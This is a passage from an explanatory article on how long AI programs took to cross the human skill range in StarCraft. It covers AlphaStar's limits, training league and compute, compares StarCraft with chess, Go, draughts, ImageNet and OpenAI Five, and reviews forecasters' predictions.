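Vinyals and colleagues also quote TLO, who wrote that playing against the new version "feels very fair". He found that AlphaStar didn't always catch everything when he attacked in several places at once. This is a specific effect one would expect from the camera, which makes his judgement more useful than general praise. But TLO had helped DeepMind choose the limits and was a co-author of the paper, so he was partly judging his own work. MaNa, who had also advised DeepMind but was not a co-author, said that the limits made for "compelling games" and that he could still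 spot weaknesses.

### How the finishing date moves

If a program only has to beat a strong professional, at whatever speed and with whatever view of the map its makers allow, the finishing date is 19 December 2018. This standard fits Korzekwa's test of who can beat whom, but it is less suitable for measuring progress in judgement or planning. In his study of the replays, he argued that we should care about better decisions rather than speed, since we already know computers are fast.

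If we count only games played under limits that professionals had agreed to, the date when programs reached Grandmaster level moves to the ladder test of summer 2019. This date is better for comparing programs with people because the new limits remove the most serious doubts about AlphaStar's speed and view of the map.

A much stricter rule would require a program to see only the screen, act at human speed and clearly beat the best players. In early 2019, Korzekwa informally surveyed 20 people, five of them connected with AI Impacts, and their median estimate was that this would take two years. No program is known to have done it yet, so by this rule the crossing that began in 1998 has lasted 28 years so far.

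Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* (September 2026) reports on 171 matches in which recent general-purpose AI models played Brood War against each other. The ten most successful set-ups averaged between 8 and 26 actions per minute, and none of the models played beyond a beginner's level. Some lost because the game went on while they were thinking. These models were not built to play StarCraft, so their results are weak evidence of what a specialised program could do today.

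The strict rule also doesn't define human speed, so two researchers could watch the same program win and disagree about whether it had met the rule. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) still lists choosing suitable limits on attention and multitasking as a difficulty in building programs that play like people.

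## Other starting dates and other games

Choosing another starting date can change the StarCraft span by nearly two decades, while counting only AlphaStar's games under the stricter ladder limits changes it by less than a year. The table shows the span from each of five possible starting dates to AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating in August 2019.

| Start | Date | Years to August 2019 | What the span measures |
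|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the first game | March 1998 | 21.4 | Calendar time |
| Programming interface for Brood War bots | 2009 | About 10 | Time with tools |
| First open bot competition | 2010 | About 9 | Time with tools and public contests |
| DeepMind announces its StarCraft II project | November 2016 | 2.8 | Time with a well-funded effort |
| Release of the StarCraft II interface | August 2017 | 2 | Time with a well-funded effort and public tools |

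Only the count from 1998 starts at beginner level as AI Impacts defines it. But that count includes eleven years when outsiders had no standard way to connect a program to the game, so it is a poor measure of how hard the problem was. By 2010 at least one bot had reached the middle of a competitive ladder, so a count from that year leaves out the earlier progress from beginner level.

The two shortest spans show how quickly a rich laboratory could reach Grandmaster level once it tried, but they leave out what DeepMind built on, including decades of neural network research and a huge archive of human games. DeepMind may also have started before the announcement, since its founder, Demis Hassabis, was calling StarCraft "the next step up" from games like Go as early as 2011.

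Progress within those two years was uneven. According to Korzekwa's timeline, Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, did not know in March 2018 whether the program could beat the best players. On 3 November he showed videos of it learning to beat the hardest built-in AI, but said it was too early in the research for people to play against it. The program beat MaNa less than seven weeks later.

### AlphaStar's training

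AlphaStar is a neural network that uses what it has observed since the start of a game to choose an action: what to do, with which units, where, and when to observe next. Vinyals and colleagues first trained it to predict what players rated above 3,500 did in 971,000 recorded games. They then trained it on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. The resulting program had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players.

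The program was only about 200 points above the weakest players it had copied, probably because small errors add up over thousands of actions and lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

Most of the measured gain then came from 44 days of reinforcement learning, in which the program plays games and adjusts itself to win more of them. AlphaStar's average rating rose by about 2,350 points, to 6,053. Under Blizzard's formula, a player at the old level would beat one at the new level less than once in 50,000 games.

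The human recordings still mattered during this stage. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so it will go back to ground units before it discovers what aircraft can do. DeepMind therefore penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from the choices that the imitating version would have made, and in some games rewarded it for following a build order taken from a human game. In small-scale tests, a version trained without any human data was rated 149, well below the easiest built-in AI at 418. A version that only imitated people was rated 936.

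Another problem was choosing opponents. The obvious method is self-play, in which a program plays against its latest version, but the program can end up back where it started even though each version beats the one before. For example, a program might learn an early attack that beats opponents who spend everything on workers. Its next version learns to build heavy defences, which stop the attack. The version after that learns to ignore defence and build workers, since its opponent never attacks, and the early attack works again.

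Playing against all earlier versions equally often prevents this, but it wastes games on opponents that the program always beats. DeepMind instead gave each opponent a weight:

weight = (1 − chance of beating that opponent)ᵖ

The number p sets how strongly the program concentrates on difficult opponents. If p is 2, an opponent it beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one it beats 90% of the time gets 0.01, so the program plays the harder opponent 25 times as often. An opponent it always beats gets no games.

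In the small-scale tests, the program trained by plain self-play was rated 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for one trained on a mixture of self-play and weighted past opponents. But the self-play program won only 46% of its games against the past version it found hardest to beat, compared with 71% for the program trained on the mixture.

Past versions can only expose the weaknesses they exploit, so DeepMind also trained agents to look for other weaknesses. It called the full system the league (unrelated to the ladder's leagues). The league had three main agents, one for each race, and nine exploiters. Three exploiters played against the main agents to find ways to beat them, and the other six looked for strategies that would beat every agent in the league.

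Even an exploiter that doesn't play well in general can force the main agent to learn a defence, by finding one early attack that the main agent can't stop. DeepMind then saved a copy of the exploiter as a permanent opponent and often reset the exploiter to the imitating version, so that it would look for another weakness. In the small-scale tests, adding exploiters of the main agents raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding the other kind as well raised it to 1,824.

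Training each of the 12 agents took 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, for 44 days. In total, that was 384 chips and about 46 chip-years, not counting earlier experiments. Each agent also played 16,000 games at once, which required ordinary processors with about 4,200 cores. The finished program could run on one high-end consumer graphics card, but few of the hobbyists and university groups who had built bots since 2009 could have paid for training on this scale.

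### Board games and image recognition

AI Impacts published estimates for four other tasks in the same month as its StarCraft entry.

| Task | Beginner level | End of count | Years | What ended the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | A program's rating passed the highest human rating |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | A program drew six games with the world champion |
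| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | A program beat the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 | A program beat a strong professional |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | A program made fewer errors than a trained person |

The standards for reaching the top level differ. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses an end date of 2006, when a program called Rybka was rated 2,902 and Garry Kasparov 2,851. It doesn't use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, because winning a match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. An end date of 1997 would have given 40 years.

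*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) also uses evidence from outside the match against a human. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and a new version that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the new one should beat him more than half the time. This assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will also do well against the people that opponent beats, which is reasonable in Go but risky in StarCraft, where strategy A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C can beat A.

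In draughts, world champion Marion Tinsley withdrew with cancer after six draws against the program Chinook, which never beat him. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) concludes that Chinook was close to the best human player, but its table lists Chinook's level as superhuman, the same label used in the StarCraft table.

StarCraft has no end date yet by the standard used for chess or Go. A standard like StarCraft's would shorten the other games' spans, since programs must have been able to beat strong professionals at chess before one could beat the world champion. So StarCraft looks faster than the board games in the table partly because its standard is easier to meet.

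The evidence for when programs reached beginner level is poor for all the board games. The chess date comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't seem to give a source. The Go date is based on informed guesses, and the draughts date on a television demonstration of a program that reportedly beat novices easily. The evidence may be poor partly because researchers have little interest in testing programs against weak players. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that for some tasks researchers had tested programs only against experts. Still, an error of five years would change the chess span by only about a tenth.

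Image classification is the exception among the five, but its human range is also unusually narrow. In the ImageNet test, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the bottom of the range at 81%, the median score of five people, including friends of Korzekwa. It sets the top at about 95%, the score of the better of two annotators who had studied the categories. Nobody classifies these pictures for a living, so there is no equivalent of a professional with ten years of practice. The bottom is also uncertain, since the five people's scores ranged from 74% to 89%. The program that passed the beginner mark in 2012 got about 85%, so it would have fallen short if AI Impacts had used the best of the five scores instead of the median.

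Computers also became much faster during the longer spans. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the leading chess program of 1984 ran on a 4 MHz processor and the leading program of 2005 on a 1,200 MHz one. Chess programmers spent decades waiting for faster machines as well as looking for better methods. StarCraft programmers had much faster computers from the start, but for most of the period they had far less money than DeepMind.

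Large neural networks reached the end points for Go, StarCraft and image classification within a few years of each other, in 2017, 2018 and 2015, so the lengths of these spans differ almost entirely because of their starting dates. In StarCraft, simple hand-written rules were probably enough to beat a beginner in 1998, but nowhere near enough to beat a professional. In image classification, no program reached the level of an untrained person until neural networks did, and they passed the trained annotator three years later.

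A long span can therefore mean that an old method reached the bottom of the human range early and then stopped improving, while a new method later covered most of that range quickly. This fits what happened in StarCraft better than 21 years of steady improvement does, so the StarCraft figure is a poor guide to how long a method that is still improving would take to cross the human range.

### OpenAI Five

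The closest comparison to AlphaStar is OpenAI Five, which DeepMind's rival OpenAI built for Dota 2. Dota 2 is a team game that, like StarCraft, has hidden information and is played in real time. Vinyals and colleagues report that OpenAI Five beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players. They point out that it played with simplified rules and a limited choice of characters, used hand-written code for some tasks, and did not have to move a camera.

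DeepMind had an interest in stressing these differences, but they are specific and important. OpenAI Five's 99.4% is not directly comparable with AlphaStar's 99.8%, because the games and their players differ. Still, with OpenAI Five, a second large laboratory had reached professional level in a complicated real-time game by 2019. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that the timing depended more on when laboratories with enough money and suitable methods took up such games than on anything peculiar to StarCraft.

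Both results come from matches against people, and *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) argues that such matches reveal little about the strengths and weaknesses of different AI methods.

### What forecasters expected

AlphaStar's first wins came earlier than many people had predicted. In August 2017 Churchill, the competition organiser, estimated that a bot would need five years to beat a human, presumably a strong one. He added that AlphaGo had beaten expectations. AlphaStar won its first matches 16 months after his estimate.

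The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did better, giving a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional by the end of 2018. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 258 people predicted when a program would impressively defeat a professional. Their median in *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat* was August 2019, with the middle half of the probability between late January 2019 and July 2020. The question resolved slightly before that range, on 24 January 2019, when DeepMind made the wins public.

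In Korzekwa's informal survey of early 2019, eight people said they had expected a program this good at around that time. Seven had expected it later, one had expected it earlier, and four had no expectation. Hindsight may have influenced some of the answers.

Predictions about the very best players were too early instead. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine-learning researchers when a program could beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". The median answers were a 10% chance within two years (2018), 50% within five (2021) and 90% within ten (2026). The wording of the question affected the answers, as a different group, asked how likely this was within ten years, gave a median of 70%.

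AlphaStar did not meet this description, because it received lists of units instead of video and did not beat the best players. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on another survey of machine-learning researchers, mistakenly says that AlphaStar used video, but correctly says that it fell short of the very best players. A later Metaculus question, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (2019), resolved as "More than 30 Nov 2023".

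Levermore (2023) checked the survey's 32 forecasts about specific tasks and judged that the StarCraft one had not come true by February 2023. He first counted it as met, but changed his mind after a reader objected that AlphaStar had not beaten the absolute champions. He found the forecasts fairly accurate overall, since the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be done by then and he counted ten. He found that progress was faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

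It is harder to say that the StarCraft forecast was wrong, because the survey asked when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In the discussion of Levermore's post, one reader argued that AlphaStar without its speed limits might well beat anyone, and that a separate program could turn the video into the lists it needs. DeepMind never tried this in public, and David Silver, one of the project's leaders, had indicated in October 2019 that his team might go no further. Nobody has demonstrated a winning program, but that doesn't show that nobody could have built one.

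Later editions of the survey kept the question. The 2023 edition included every task from 2016, whether or not the researchers running it thought AI had already done it (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The paper lists six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, and StarCraft is not one of them.

The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (October 2025), uses the same wording about beating the best players from a video of the screen. It also compares the 2022 and 2023 forecasts, which moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. The StarCraft forecast moved later, even though respondents' forecast for AI that could do every human task moved 13 years earlier.
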